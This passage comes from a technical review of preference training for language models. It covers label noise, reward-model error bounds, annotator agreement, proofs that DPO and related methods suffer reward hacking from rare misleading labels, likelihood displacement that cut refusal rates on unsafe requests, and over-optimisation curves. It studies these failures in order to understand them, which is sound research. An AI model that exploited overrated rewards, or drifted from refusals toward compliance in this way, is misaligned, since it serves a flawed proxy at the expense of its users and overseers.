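Suppose that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels comes out reversed, whatever the pair. A response that would have won with probability $p$ now wins with probability

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \tfrac12 + (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

If $\varepsilon$ is below one half, $p'$ is above one half whenever $p$ is. With unlimited labels, the better response in a directly compared pair therefore still gets the higher reward, but by a smaller margin. At a 20% flip rate, a reward gap of 1 shrinks to 0.57 and a gap of 3 to 1.22. No learned gap can exceed $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39.

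The worse of two responses can look better by chance only when the number of comparisons is finite, and randomly flipped labels make this more likely. If the true reward gap is 1 and 20% of labels are flipped, a single label is wrong 36% of the time, compared with 27% without flips. The error rate for a majority vote of nine labels rises from 6.5% to 19%, and for 25 labels it rises from 0.7% to about 8%.

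The guarantee does not extend to responses that people never compare directly. Flips shrink large reward gaps by a greater proportion than small ones, so a long chain of small gaps can add up to more than a single gap that is truly larger. For example, suppose responses A, B, C and D have true rewards 0, 1.5, 3 and 4, and people compare only D with A, B with A, and C with B. At a 20% flip rate and with unlimited labels, the three learned gaps are 1.32, 0.80 and 0.80. The fit puts D 1.32 above A and C about 1.6 above A, so it wrongly ranks C above D. Random flips cause a systematic error here, which more comparisons of the same pairs would not correct. Enough direct comparisons of C and D would correct it, and so would a fit that allows for flips. It is unclear how often this happens in real datasets, but most pairs of responses in them have no direct comparison.

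Im and Li prove a result for finite samples in a simplified setting. Every prompt has the same two candidate answers, and the prompts form two clusters in feature space, one for each preferred answer. They show that, after a limited amount of training on $N$ labels, the model makes almost no errors on new prompts as long as the clusters are well separated and

$$\varepsilon \;\le\; \frac12 - O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

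where the hidden constant is larger for looser clusters. Going from 100 labels to 10,000 shrinks the required margin below one half about sevenfold. At $\varepsilon = 1/2$ the expected error rate is exactly one half, because the labels are coin tosses. The model can tolerate so many flips because each label informs its predictions for every other prompt in the cluster.

### Evidence shared through features

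A neural reward model similarly uses each comparison to score other responses. If the score is a weighted sum of features, comparing two responses gives evidence about the weights of the features in which they differ, and those weights affect the score of every response. A response that isn't in the dataset can still get an accurate score if people have compared many pairs that differ in its features, so coverage depends on features as well as exact responses.

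Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, put a bound on the error. Let $\phi(x,y)$ be a list of $d$ fixed features, and suppose that the true reward is exactly $\theta^*\!\cdot\phi(x,y)$ for some unknown weights $\theta^*$. Write $z_i$ for the difference in features between the two responses of comparison $i$, and collect these differences in the matrix $\Sigma = \frac1n\sum_i z_i z_i^\top$. Then for any $\lambda > 0$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the maximum-likelihood weights $\hat\theta$ satisfy

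$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{2+e^{-LB}+e^{LB}}$$

Here $\|v\|_M$ means $\sqrt{v^\top M v}$, $C$ is a constant, $L$ is the greatest length of a feature vector and $B$ the greatest length allowed for the weight vector. The number $\gamma$ is the value of $p(1-p)$ at a reward gap of $LB$, so it plays the same part as in the standard error for one pair. (Two feature vectors of length $L$ can produce a gap of up to $2LB$, and a later theorem in the paper uses that more cautious value.)

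The bound limits the error in the weights, measured in a way that counts well-covered directions more heavily. To get the error in one reward gap, let $z$ be the difference in features between the two responses. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

$$|z\cdot(\hat\theta-\theta^*)| \;\le\; \|z\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}\;\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}$$

The first factor on the right is large when the dataset contains few pairs that differ in the way these two do.

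Suppose there are 1,000 comparisons and two features. In 990 of the pairs, the responses differ by one unit in the first feature only, and in the other ten they differ by one unit in the second only. With $\lambda$ close to zero, the first factor is about 1 for a new pair that differs by one unit in the first feature and 10 for one that differs by one unit in the second. The score for the second feature is as uncertain as if the dataset had only ten comparisons. If every response had its own feature, the bound would again depend on how often each pair was compared. In the three-response example above, the factor is 1 for the pair compared 1,000 times and about 32 for the pair compared once.

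Sharing also spreads mistakes. If the ten labels for the second feature happen to be misleading, the model misjudges every response with that feature, and an optimiser can raise the score by adding the feature to almost any answer.

The bound is of little use for predicting the actual error. With the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, 100,000 comparisons and $LB = 3$, it is about 4.5 times the unknown constant $C$, which is more than most reward gaps. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao suggest that the features of meaningful text usually lie in a region of much lower dimension, which would make the practical error smaller. The bound also assumes fixed features, but developers ordinarily train the whole network. If the true reward is not a weighted sum of the features, the part they cannot express remains as systematic error. The bound is still a good guide to where the error is large, and pessimistic estimation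 uses it for this.

### How noisy the datasets are

Researchers can't count the labels that contradict the true reward, so they usually measure how often two people agree. One of the most cited figures comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, in which 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared answers from six models to 80 questions. On the first question of each conversation, two people who both picked a winner chose the same one 81% of the time. When ties were counted as a third option, two people agreed 63% of the time.

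Agreement between judges varies a good deal with the task. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), two of the paper's authors each judged the same 200 pairs of chatbot responses and agreed on 78%. For *RRHF* (2023), crowd workers compared responses to prompts from Anthropic's HH dataset of conversations. On 30 shared pairs, two workers gave the same label 57.7% of the time but contradicted each other only 15.6% of the time. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), people with graduate training compared ten pairs of AI-written research reports, and any two agreed 58% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from coin tosses.

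Two people who judge independently usually disagree more often than either is wrong. If each picks the better response with probability $a$, they agree with probability $a^2+(1-a)^2$. An agreement rate of 81% then corresponds to $a = 0.89$, so each person is wrong 11% of the time, although they disagree 19% of the time. Agreement of 78% corresponds to an error rate of 13%, and 58% to one of 30%. Shared bias makes the true error rate higher than this estimate, because people who share it agree on the wrong answer. The same is true of AI judges. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that three of them agreed pairwise on 84% to 91% of 454 grading criteria, and warns that this does not rule out shared biases.

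Papers on robust training often state that 20 to 40% of preference labels are noisy. The figure comes from the abstract of Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, which supports it with a table of earlier results. The table's only entry for human labels is 19 to 37%, credited to the MT-Bench paper. Those numbers are 100% minus the agreement rates of 81% and 63%. Gao, Alon and Metzler describe them as the share of crowd workers' preferences that are noisy, meaning they contradict the ground truth. But the MT-Bench paper calls its annotators "expert-level" and contrasts them with crowd workers. It also compared them with one another, not with a ground truth, and the 37% includes cases where one person picked a winner and the other called a tie. The rest of the table concerns AI judges and reward models. The 20 to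 40% figure is therefore a range of disagreement rates from several sources, and a poor estimate of how many human labels are wrong.

A second approach looks for labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used a program called Cleanlab to do this on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP. These rates probably differ more because of the method than because of the annotators. Pan and colleagues treat each prompt with one response as a separate item, but HH-RLHF records choices between two responses. A poor response that beat a worse one is therefore labelled a winner, and a classifier given that response alone can reasonably predict that it lost. Im and Li repeat a lower figure for HH-RLHF,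 more than 25%, from two other papers.

The randomness in the Bradley-Terry model could account for much of the measured disagreement. Gao, Alon and Metzler sampled labels from the scores of a gold reward model and tuned the temperature to reach chosen noise rates. Their settings imply that at a temperature of 1, which is the plain Bradley-Terry model, 20 to 25% of labels would contradict the gold order for summaries and 25 to 30% for dialogue, even with no careless annotators. The exact percentages mean little because the scale of a gold reward is somewhat arbitrary. The MT-Bench results fit the same explanation, since GPT-4's verdicts matched those of human judges on about 70% of comparisons between models of similar strength and on nearly all of them when one model was far better.

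## Poor responses that look good and good responses that look bad

Chance errors in preference labels push some learned rewards up and others down. Rashidinejad and Tian describe two resulting failures, both involving responses that the dataset rarely compares. In Type I Reward Hacking, a poor response looks better than it is, and training makes it too probable. In Type II Reward Hacking, a good response looks worse than it is, and training makes it less probable. If the model was already producing that good response, training makes the model worse.

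The names apply only when errors in the learned reward lead to a bad policy. It can score a poor response too high but still well below the good ones, in which case training does little harm.

Rashidinejad and Tian prove that several popular training methods can fail both because poor responses look good and because good responses look bad. Their proofs use problems with only three options, in which every label follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the errors come from chance alone and not from careless or biased labellers.

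### One wrong label for a poor option

Take three options and no prompt, a set-up that statisticians call a multi-armed bandit. Option 1 has true reward 1 and option 3 has true reward 0. Each of the $N$ comparisons pits option 1 against option 3 with probability $1/N$, and otherwise pits option 1 against option 2. Option 3 therefore appears once on average, however large the dataset. (Zhu and colleagues used the same device in their example of a reward model with a large loss on new comparisons.) The chance that it appears exactly once is

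$$N\cdot\frac1N\left(1-\frac1N\right)^{N-1} = \left(1-\frac1N\right)^{N-1} \ge\; \frac1e$$

In that single comparison, option 3 beats option 1 with probability $\sigma(-1) = 1/(1+e)$, or 27%. Both events happen together with probability at least $1/(e(1+e))$, about 10%.

The policy gives each option a probability through a number $\theta(y)$, called a logit:

$$\pi_\theta(y) = \frac{e^{\theta(y)}}{e^{\theta(1)}+e^{\theta(2)}+e^{\theta(3)}}, \qquad 0 \le \theta(y) \le 1$$

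Because the logits must stay between 0 and 1, no option can have a probability above 58% or below 16%. The proof also supposes that an oracle supplies the best possible logits for options 1 and 2, so DPO has to choose only $\theta(3)$. If $\theta_0$ stands for the initial model's logits, the only part of the DPO objective that involves $\theta(3)$ is

$$\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[(\theta(3)-\theta_0(3)) - (\theta(1)-\theta_0(1))\big]\Big)$$

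This expression keeps rising as $\theta(3)$ rises, so DPO sets $\theta(3)$ to its cap of 1, whatever the value of $\beta$.

Rashidinejad and Tian work through two versions of the problem. In one, option 2 is also worth 0 and the initial model gives all three options the same probability, so its average true reward is 0.33. The best policy has logits 1, 0 and 0 and an average reward of $e/(e+2) = 0.58$. After training on the wrong label, DPO ends with logits 1, 0 and 1 and an average reward of $e/(2e+1) = 0.42$. This is still better than the initial model, but the policy produces a worthless option as often as the good one.

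The paper sets all three initial logits to 1 in this version, which weakens the example. Option 3's logit is already at its maximum, so the wrong label cannot raise it. The option's probability rises from 33% to 42% only because option 2's logit falls. DPO would reach the same 42% if the dataset never compared option 3, which happens about 37% of the time in a large dataset. Setting the initial logits to 0 describes the same model and fixes the example, because the wrong label then raises $\theta(3)$ from 0 to 1. The final probability is again 42%.

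In the version with a strong start, option 2 is worth 1, like option 1. The initial logits are 1, 1 and 0, which is already the best policy, with an average true reward of 0.84. The whole loss comes from the single wrong label, which raises the probability of the worthless option from 16% to 33% and lowers the average true reward to 0.67.

### One wrong label for a good option

For Type II, the rare option is the good one. It has true reward 1, the other two options have true reward 0, and nearly all the comparisons are between those two. The initial model is again the best policy and produces the good option 58% of the time. With the same probability of at least 10%, the dataset compares the good option exactly once and the label marks it as the worse response. DPO then lowers the good option's logit from 1 to 0, which makes all three options equally probable and reduces the average true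 reward from 0.58 to 0.33.

Preference training could not have improved the model here. Even if the one label had been right, DPO would have left the good option at its cap and the model at 0.58. The other $N-1$ comparisons cannot help either, since they only rank two worthless options.

Damage to the initial model, which Rashidinejad and Tian include in their description of Type II, does not by itself distinguish the two types, because the strong-start version of Type I also begins at the best policy. In the strong-start version, training raises the probability of a poor option that looks good, while in Type II it lowers the probability of a good option that looks bad.

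A single wrong label between a good and a poor response could in principle make the poor one look good or the good one look bad. The Bradley-Terry model fits only the gap between their rewards, so the label alone makes the poor response look better and the good one look worse by the same amount. Which reward moves more depends on the other comparisons. If the good response has hundreds of them, they hold its learned reward in place and the poor response rises above it. If the poor response has many instead, the good response drops below it. Many preference datasets contain just one pair for each prompt, so a wrong label raises the poor response's reward and lowers the good one's unless shared features supply more evidence.

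### Which methods fail

Together, the two propositions cover DPO and four related methods. IPO aims for a fixed gap of $1/(2\tau)$ between the log-probability ratios, $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, of the chosen and rejected responses, rather than widening the gap without limit. SimPO drops the reference policy, compares average log-probabilities per token, and sets a target margin $\gamma$ between them. χPO adds a chi-squared divergence to DPO's KL penalty to penalise large increases in probability more heavily. The fourth method adds a supervised term, weighted by $\eta$, to DPO's loss to raise the probability of every chosen response.

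| | Type I (Proposition 1) | Type II (Proposition 2) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | every $\beta > 0$ | every $\beta > 0$ |
| SimPO | every $\beta > 0$ and every $\gamma$ | every $\beta > 0$ and every $\gamma$ |
| IPO | every $\tau > 0$ | $0 < \tau \le 1$ |
| χPO | $0 < \beta \le 1/3$ | $0 < \beta \le 1$ |
| DPO with a supervised term | not covered | every $\beta > 0$ and $\eta \ge 0$ |
| Number of comparisons | $N \ge 2$ | $N \ge 3$ |
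| Loss against the best policy | more than 0.15 | more than 0.1 |

In both columns, the failure occurs with probability at least $1/(e(1+e))$. The propositions show that, for the listed settings, the method fails on some three-option problem, not that it fails on most problems or that all the methods fail on the same problem. DPO with a supervised term is absent from the Type I column because that term favours responses that were often chosen in the data. The term does not help in the Type II problem, where nearly all the chosen responses are worthless.

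The result for IPO is the most surprising, because its designers wanted to reduce overfitting. In the uniform-start problem, IPO chooses $\theta(3)$ to minimise

$$\left(\theta(3) - 1 - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

The target, $1 + 1/(2\tau)$, lies above the cap for every $\tau$, so IPO ends at $\theta(3) = 1$, just as DPO does. IPO would fail even without caps, because a lone label is always unanimous and so gets the full gap. With $\tau = 0.5$, IPO would place option 3 a full unit above option 1 because of one label, but option 1 only 0.46 above option 2, because option 2 wins 27% of their many comparisons. The policy would then choose option 3 about 63% of the time, and its reward would be 0.23, less than the initial model's 0.33.

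Rashidinejad and Tian regard their result as stronger than earlier arguments that DPO over-optimises. Those arguments depend on unlimited rewards, on training that changes the logits of options the data never compares, or on events whose probability tends to zero. Type I hacking of DPO in the strong-start problem requires none of these. The uniform-start problem, as the paper sets it up, is less convincing, because DPO does no worse there with the wrong label than with no label.

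### Why a small KL divergence prevents neither failure

Training hardly changes the policy in any of the three problems. The table gives the average true reward of each policy and the KL divergence of the trained policy from the initial model, calculated from the logits above.

| Problem | Initial model | Best policy | After DPO | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type I, uniform start | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
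| Type I, strong start | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Type II | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

For comparison, best-of-N with two draws can diverge from the initial model by 0.19 nats. In the uniform-start problem, the best policy diverges by 0.12 nats, which is more than the policy DPO finds. A divergence limit strict enough to exclude DPO's bad policy would exclude the best one too.

A stronger penalty does not help DPO in these problems, because $\beta$ only rescales the gap inside the logistic function, and DPO goes to the cap anyway. $\beta$ would affect training with a separate, bounded reward model, but such training would treat well-supported and poorly supported rewards alike. Suppose the reward model gave options 1 and 3 a reward of 1 each in the uniform-start problem. The optimal policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\hat r/\beta}$ up to a constant, would give both options the same probability,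 even though one reward rests on $N-1$ comparisons and the other on one.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) likewise criticises RLHF and DPO in general for lacking pessimism and maximising the learned reward as if it were exact.

The KL penalty also measures the wrong distance, because it compares the learned policy with the initial model rather than with the data. Offline reinforcement learning, which learns decisions from a fixed record of past ones, traditionally starts from a dataset alone. The main danger is then that the learned policy may choose options the data hardly covers. Developers who train a language model on preferences start from an initial model as well as a dataset, and the two don't match if other models wrote the responses in the dataset. Rashidinejad and Tian define two types of failure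 because of these two mismatches, or distribution shifts.

In the uniform-start problem, option 3 makes up $1/(2N)$ of the responses in the data on average, but the policy produces it 42% of the time after DPO, which is a shift between the learned policy and the data. In the Type II problem, the good option makes up the same tiny share of the data, but the initial model produces it 58% of the time, so the shift exists before training begins. The KL penalty limits only the distance between the learned policy and the initial model, so it limits neither shift.

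If the pairs came from the initial model itself, a limit on that distance would also keep the policy near the data. About 49% of pairs in the Type II problem would then compare the good option with a worthless one. With 1,000 comparisons, that gives nearly 490 chances to learn that the option is good, so a misleading majority becomes extremely unlikely. Proposition 1 does not contradict the guarantee proved for χPO because, as Rashidinejad and Tian point out, that guarantee applies when the preference data come from the initial model. This condition rules out reusing comparisons between other models' responses.

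Sampling from the initial model would help less with a real language model, because two long responses are seldom identical and each might still receive only one label. The comparisons would cover the kinds of response the model produces, but whether a label on one response affects the score of another would depend on the features they share.

A strong penalty can also worsen reward hacking in later training. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO at three penalty strengths. They then trained each version further on its own responses, using an ensemble of learned rewards, and measured true performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The stronger the penalty had been, the more damage reward hacking did in this second stage. *Pessimism's Paradox* attributes this to a loss of variety in the model's output, which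 is a different mechanism from the one in the three-option problems.

### How much depends on the construction

The rare option's share of the comparisons is $1/N$, so the problem changes with the size of the dataset. With ten times as many comparisons, the rare option is ten times rarer. The chance of failure can therefore stay at 10% or more for every $N$.

If the distribution of comparisons is fixed, the failure becomes less likely as the dataset grows. Suppose that 1% of comparisons in the strong-start problem involve option 3, whatever the size of the dataset. Training then does damage only if option 3 wins more of its comparisons than it loses.

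| Comparisons in the dataset | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected comparisons of option 3 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Chance that option 3 wins more than it loses | 12% | 5% | below 0.01% |

By the definitions used here, both types of failure come from sampling error. More comparisons would remove them, provided that each option's chance of being compared stayed fixed as the dataset grew. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes a threshold in the number of comparisons, roughly equal to a coefficient that measures how poorly the data cover the target policy. Beyond this threshold the error can fall as data accumulate, and the paper proves a limit on how fast any purely offline method can reduce it in the worst case. In the Type II problem, the number of comparisons never gets well past such a threshold, because the best policy produces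 the good option about $1.15N$ times as often as it occurs in the data, and this ratio grows in proportion to the size of the dataset.

Preference datasets usually grow through new prompts and new responses, so they are closer to the shrinking-share case than to the fixed-distribution case. Suppose a dataset contained 10,000 prompts, each an independent copy of the strong-start problem with its own $N$ comparisons. Training would raise a worthless option on about 12% of the prompts, and the average true reward would be roughly 0.02 lower than before training. Adding more prompts would make that loss more predictable without reducing it. In a language model the prompts are not independent, because they share features through which evidence from one prompt affects others, and this can reduce the loss or spread it.

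The capped logits are less of a weakness than they may seem. They keep the losses small because no option can gain or lose much probability. Without the caps, the single wrong label would lead DPO to raise option 3 without limit, and the true reward would fall towards 0. The caps also limit the best policy's reward to only 0.58 or 0.84, so a gap of 0.15 is a sizeable part of the reward a policy could get. The absolute numbers don't carry over to a language model, whose response probabilities range over many orders of magnitude.

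The oracle is unrealistic, but it helps DPO. Suppose that DPO has to fit all three logits itself, that the dataset is large, and that the labels for the frequently compared pair match their true proportions. In the Type II problem, the two worthless options can then rise together without worsening the fit to their comparisons. DPO raises both to the cap and drops the good option to 0, so the average true reward is 0.16, compared with 0.33 with the oracle. The strong-start problem ends at 0.42 instead of 0.67. The uniform-start problem still ends at 0.42 if $\beta$ is below 1, but falls to 0.31 at $\beta = 2$.

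The 10% figure bounds the probability of one particular accident. It doesn't describe the other 90% of datasets, some of which go wrong through two or three misleading labels and many of which cause no trouble. The propositions show that these methods have no general protection against rare comparisons. Experiments are needed to determine how often the problem occurs and how much over-optimisation it explains.

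### Which error does more harm

The two types of error can have unequal effects when there are many possible responses, even though they look symmetrical in problems with three options. Suppose an initial model gives equal probability to twenty responses, of which ten have true reward 1 and ten have true reward 0. With an accurate learned reward and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimised policy's average true reward is above 0.999. If the learned reward overrates one worthless response, giving it 2 instead of 0, the policy produces that response more than 99.9% of the time and its average true reward is almost 0. If the learned reward instead underrates one good response, giving it 0, the policy produces the other nine good responses almost all the time and its average true reward is still above 0.999.

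An optimiser searches for high rewards, so a single overrated response can end up with nearly all the probability. An underrated response matters when there are few good alternatives, or when the error covers a whole class of responses. Suppose that, by chance, a few labels go against responses that ask a clarifying question. A reward model that learned this pattern would give all such responses lower scores, and training could remove a useful behaviour from the initial model. The trained model would seldom ask clarifying questions, so annotators labelling its new responses would have few chances to correct the error.

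Work on over-optimisation has mostly concerned the Type I direction. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025), for instance, says that over-optimisation often results from overestimated rewards for low-quality responses outside the data's distribution. It treats corrupted labels as a separate problem and models them by adding an error term to the reward gap in each affected comparison. In the three-option problems, ordinary Bradley-Terry chance produces the wrong label without any such term.

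A guarantee against Type I failure may offer little protection against Type II. Pessimistic methods are typically guaranteed to find a policy about as good as the best one that the data cover well. In the Type II problem, the data cover only the two worthless options well, so a method could meet that guarantee and still lose the good option. For this reason, Rashidinejad and Tian combine a pessimistic objective, POWER, with dynamic labels, which reduce the influence of doubtful comparisons.

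The names "Type I" and "Type II" suggest an analogy with hypothesis testing, where a Type I error rejects a true null hypothesis and a Type II error fails to reject a false one. The two sets of names match if the null hypothesis is that a response is poor. But a statistician chooses the acceptable rate of Type I errors before running a test, often 5%, and the rate of Type II errors then depends on the amount of data and the size of the effect. In preference training, nobody chooses an error rate. The Bradley-Terry model fixes the chance of a wrong label, and a wrong label can cause either error. The closest equivalent to a threshold is the degree of pessimism, which a developer could increase to guard against overrated responses at the risk of rejecting good ones.

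### Failures that look similar

Training can also leave a good response with too little probability even when the learned reward is accurate. This under-optimisation happens when the penalty holds the policy too close to the initial model. Suppose a good response has an initial probability of 1% and a correct lead of 1 in learned reward over everything else. The optimised policy produces it only 2.7% of the time with $\beta = 1$, but 99.6% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$. Weakening the penalty makes a Type II error worse, however. If the learned reward wrongly places a good response 1 below an alternative with the same initial probability, the policy produces the good one 27% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and less than 0.01% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. Because one value of $\beta$ applies to all prompts, Rashidinejad and Tian warn that lowering it may reduce under-optimisation for some prompts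 and increase over-optimisation for others.

A poor response can also look good without any chance error. Liu and colleagues describe reward hacking as decision-making with a misspecified model, meaning that the problem is the form of the learned reward, not just a shortage of data. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three responses whose true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned reward mixes these values with an irrelevant quality that the worst response has in abundance, and scores the responses 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The initial model produces each of the first two responses 49% of the time and the worst one 2% of the time. The learned reward ranks the two common responses correctly, so it looks useful on ordinary output.

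In that example, "rare" means that the initial model rarely produces the bad response, whereas in the Type I problem it means that the data contains few comparisons involving it. A KL penalty therefore does help here. At $\beta = 0.1$ the bad response's small lead in reward cannot make up for its low initial probability, and the average true value rises from 0.74 to 0.82. At $\beta = 0.001$ the policy produces almost nothing but the bad response, and the average drops to 0.40. More labels would not remove the error in the reward if they rewarded the same irrelevant quality.

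Likelihood displacement is the failure most easily confused with Type II. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the training loss also falls. The DPO loss depends only on the gap in log-probability between the preferred and the rejected response, so both can become less probable as long as the rejected one's log-probability falls more. The lost probability goes to other responses. The paper calls the displacement benign if those responses are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

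To rule out other explanations, the experimenters trained models on a single prompt with answers one token long. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. After supervised training on the preferred answers, they applied DPO to one prompt chosen at random, and repeated this ten times for each pair of answers. In OLMo-1B, training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point and raised the probability of "Yes". In Llama-3-8B, training it to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the probability mostly shifted to harmless variants such as "yes" in lower case. The experimenters assigned the preferences themselves, so no label was wrong.

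The cause lies in how a language model represents tokens. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers $h$, and gives each token $z$ a logit equal to the inner product of $h$ with that token's own list, $W_z$. A DPO update moves $h$ in the direction $W_{+} - W_{-}$, the difference between the preferred and the rejected token. To a first approximation, the logit of any token $z$ therefore changes in proportion to

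$$\langle W_z,\; W_{+} - W_{-}\rangle$$

Suppose, for simplicity, that each $W_z$ is a single number for how negative the answer is, with "Yes" at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 2. Preferring "No" to "Never" gives a direction of $1 - 2 = -1$. Each unit of training then lowers the logit of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 2, and raises that of "Yes" by 1. If the model starts at 85% "No", 10% "Never" and 5% "Yes", two units of training bring it to about 24% "No", 0.4% "Never" and 76% "Yes". The logit gap between "No" and "Never" has widened, which reduces the loss, but the model now usually says "Yes".

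For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score, CHES, from the model's internal representations of the two responses. They trained three models on subsets of 512 comparisons taken from different points in the data ranked by this score. In the UltraFeedback dataset, the higher a subset's scores, the more the log-probability of preferred responses fell. Similarity measured by edits to the text was not a useful predictor of these falls.

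Displacement can make a model less safe. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of responses that each model had generated. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, and training the model to prefer one refusal over the other shifted probability towards complying. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall. They also acknowledge that DPO often improves general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is frequently benign.

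This experiment separates the causes less clearly than the single-token experiment. A reward model labelled one of two refusals as preferred, and some of its labels may have been arbitrary. But random labels gave similar results, so the fall in refusals does not depend on which refusal was labelled as preferred.

A developer can tell the two failures apart by checking the label. In a Type II failure, the good response loses probability because it was labelled as the worse one, whereas in likelihood displacement it loses probability despite being labelled as the better one. Displacement can't happen in the three-option problems, because each option has its own logit and a comparison directly changes only two of them. Correct labels would prevent the Type II failure but not displacement. The two may often occur together, because responses of nearly equal quality get almost random labels, and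 if they are also similar in wording and meaning, they are the kind of pair most likely to cause displacement.

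## How dataset size and optimisation pressure set the point of over-optimisation

The three-option problems show that a few misleading labels can ruin a policy, but they do not show how far a developer can optimise a real language model with a dataset of a given size. To study this, researchers have plotted gold reward against KL divergence from the reference policy. The curve usually rises, peaks and then falls. The number of comparisons used to learn the reward affects the peak's height and the KL divergence at which it occurs.

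### The first curves

Gao and colleagues published the first extensive measurements in 2022. They optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against reward models of different sizes, all trained on noiseless labels from the gold model. Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, and set the initial policy's gold reward to zero. Two formulas then fitted the average gold reward, one for best-of-N and one for reinforcement learning:

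$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ take different values for the two methods. The first sets how steeply the gold reward climbs, and the second how soon it turns down. Under the best-of-N formula, the peak lies at $d = a/2b$ and has height $a^2/4b$. The gold reward is back at its starting value at $d = a/b$, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. Under the reinforcement-learning formula, the peak lies at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, and the whole gain is gone at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. (The second formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it cannot hold for very small divergences.)

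Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results only up to $N = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats. The formula then predicted the results up to $N = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats, which is a harder test than fitting data they had already seen.

The smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses by a small reward model's score was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a tornado, which had a much higher score but a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold reward of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

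A KL penalty did little to change these curves. A stronger penalty made a run settle at a smaller KL divergence, but the gold reward at any given divergence stayed the same. Gao and colleagues compare the effect to stopping the run early, and warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

More comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the data barely helped. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 on held-out data, where pure guessing gives 0.693. Four passes over the same comparisons gave 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 gave 0.655. The coefficients $a$ and $b$ changed smoothly with the size of the reward model but showed no such clear pattern as the dataset grew, so a developer who added data could not work out how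 much further it was safe to optimise.

### The same hump in DPO

DPO over-optimises even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC (which applies a hinge loss to the same reward gap), each at seven penalty strengths, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, win rates often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, so the decline does not depend on repeated exposure to the same labels. The smallest model over-optimised almost at once, while the largest hardly did so when trained with IPO.

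Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates well, but so did a plain quadratic in $d$. The fit is therefore better evidence for a rise and then a fall in win rate than for that particular formula.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the data constrain the policy. Suppose two people compare the same two responses and disagree, and nobody compares a third response with either. If the reference policy makes the first two equally probable, any trained policy that also does so minimises the DPO loss. This includes a policy that splits all its probability between those two and one that gives nearly all of it to the third. They also found little or no relation between the accuracy of a DPO or SLiC model's implicit reward and the quality of its summaries.

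### Two ceilings on the gain

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed the missing law for dataset size. They assume a large universe of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. (In this section, $\sigma$ is not the logistic function.) Each response is admissible for a given prompt with probability $p$. A larger $p$ makes evidence gathered for one prompt more useful for another. The dataset holds labels for $M$ pairs, chosen without knowledge of the rewards.

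The initial policy also picks responses without information about rewards, so its average true reward is $\mu$. The optimised policy can use all the labels, as long as its average KL divergence from the initial policy is at most $K$. Its gain, $\Delta$, is its average true reward minus $\mu$.

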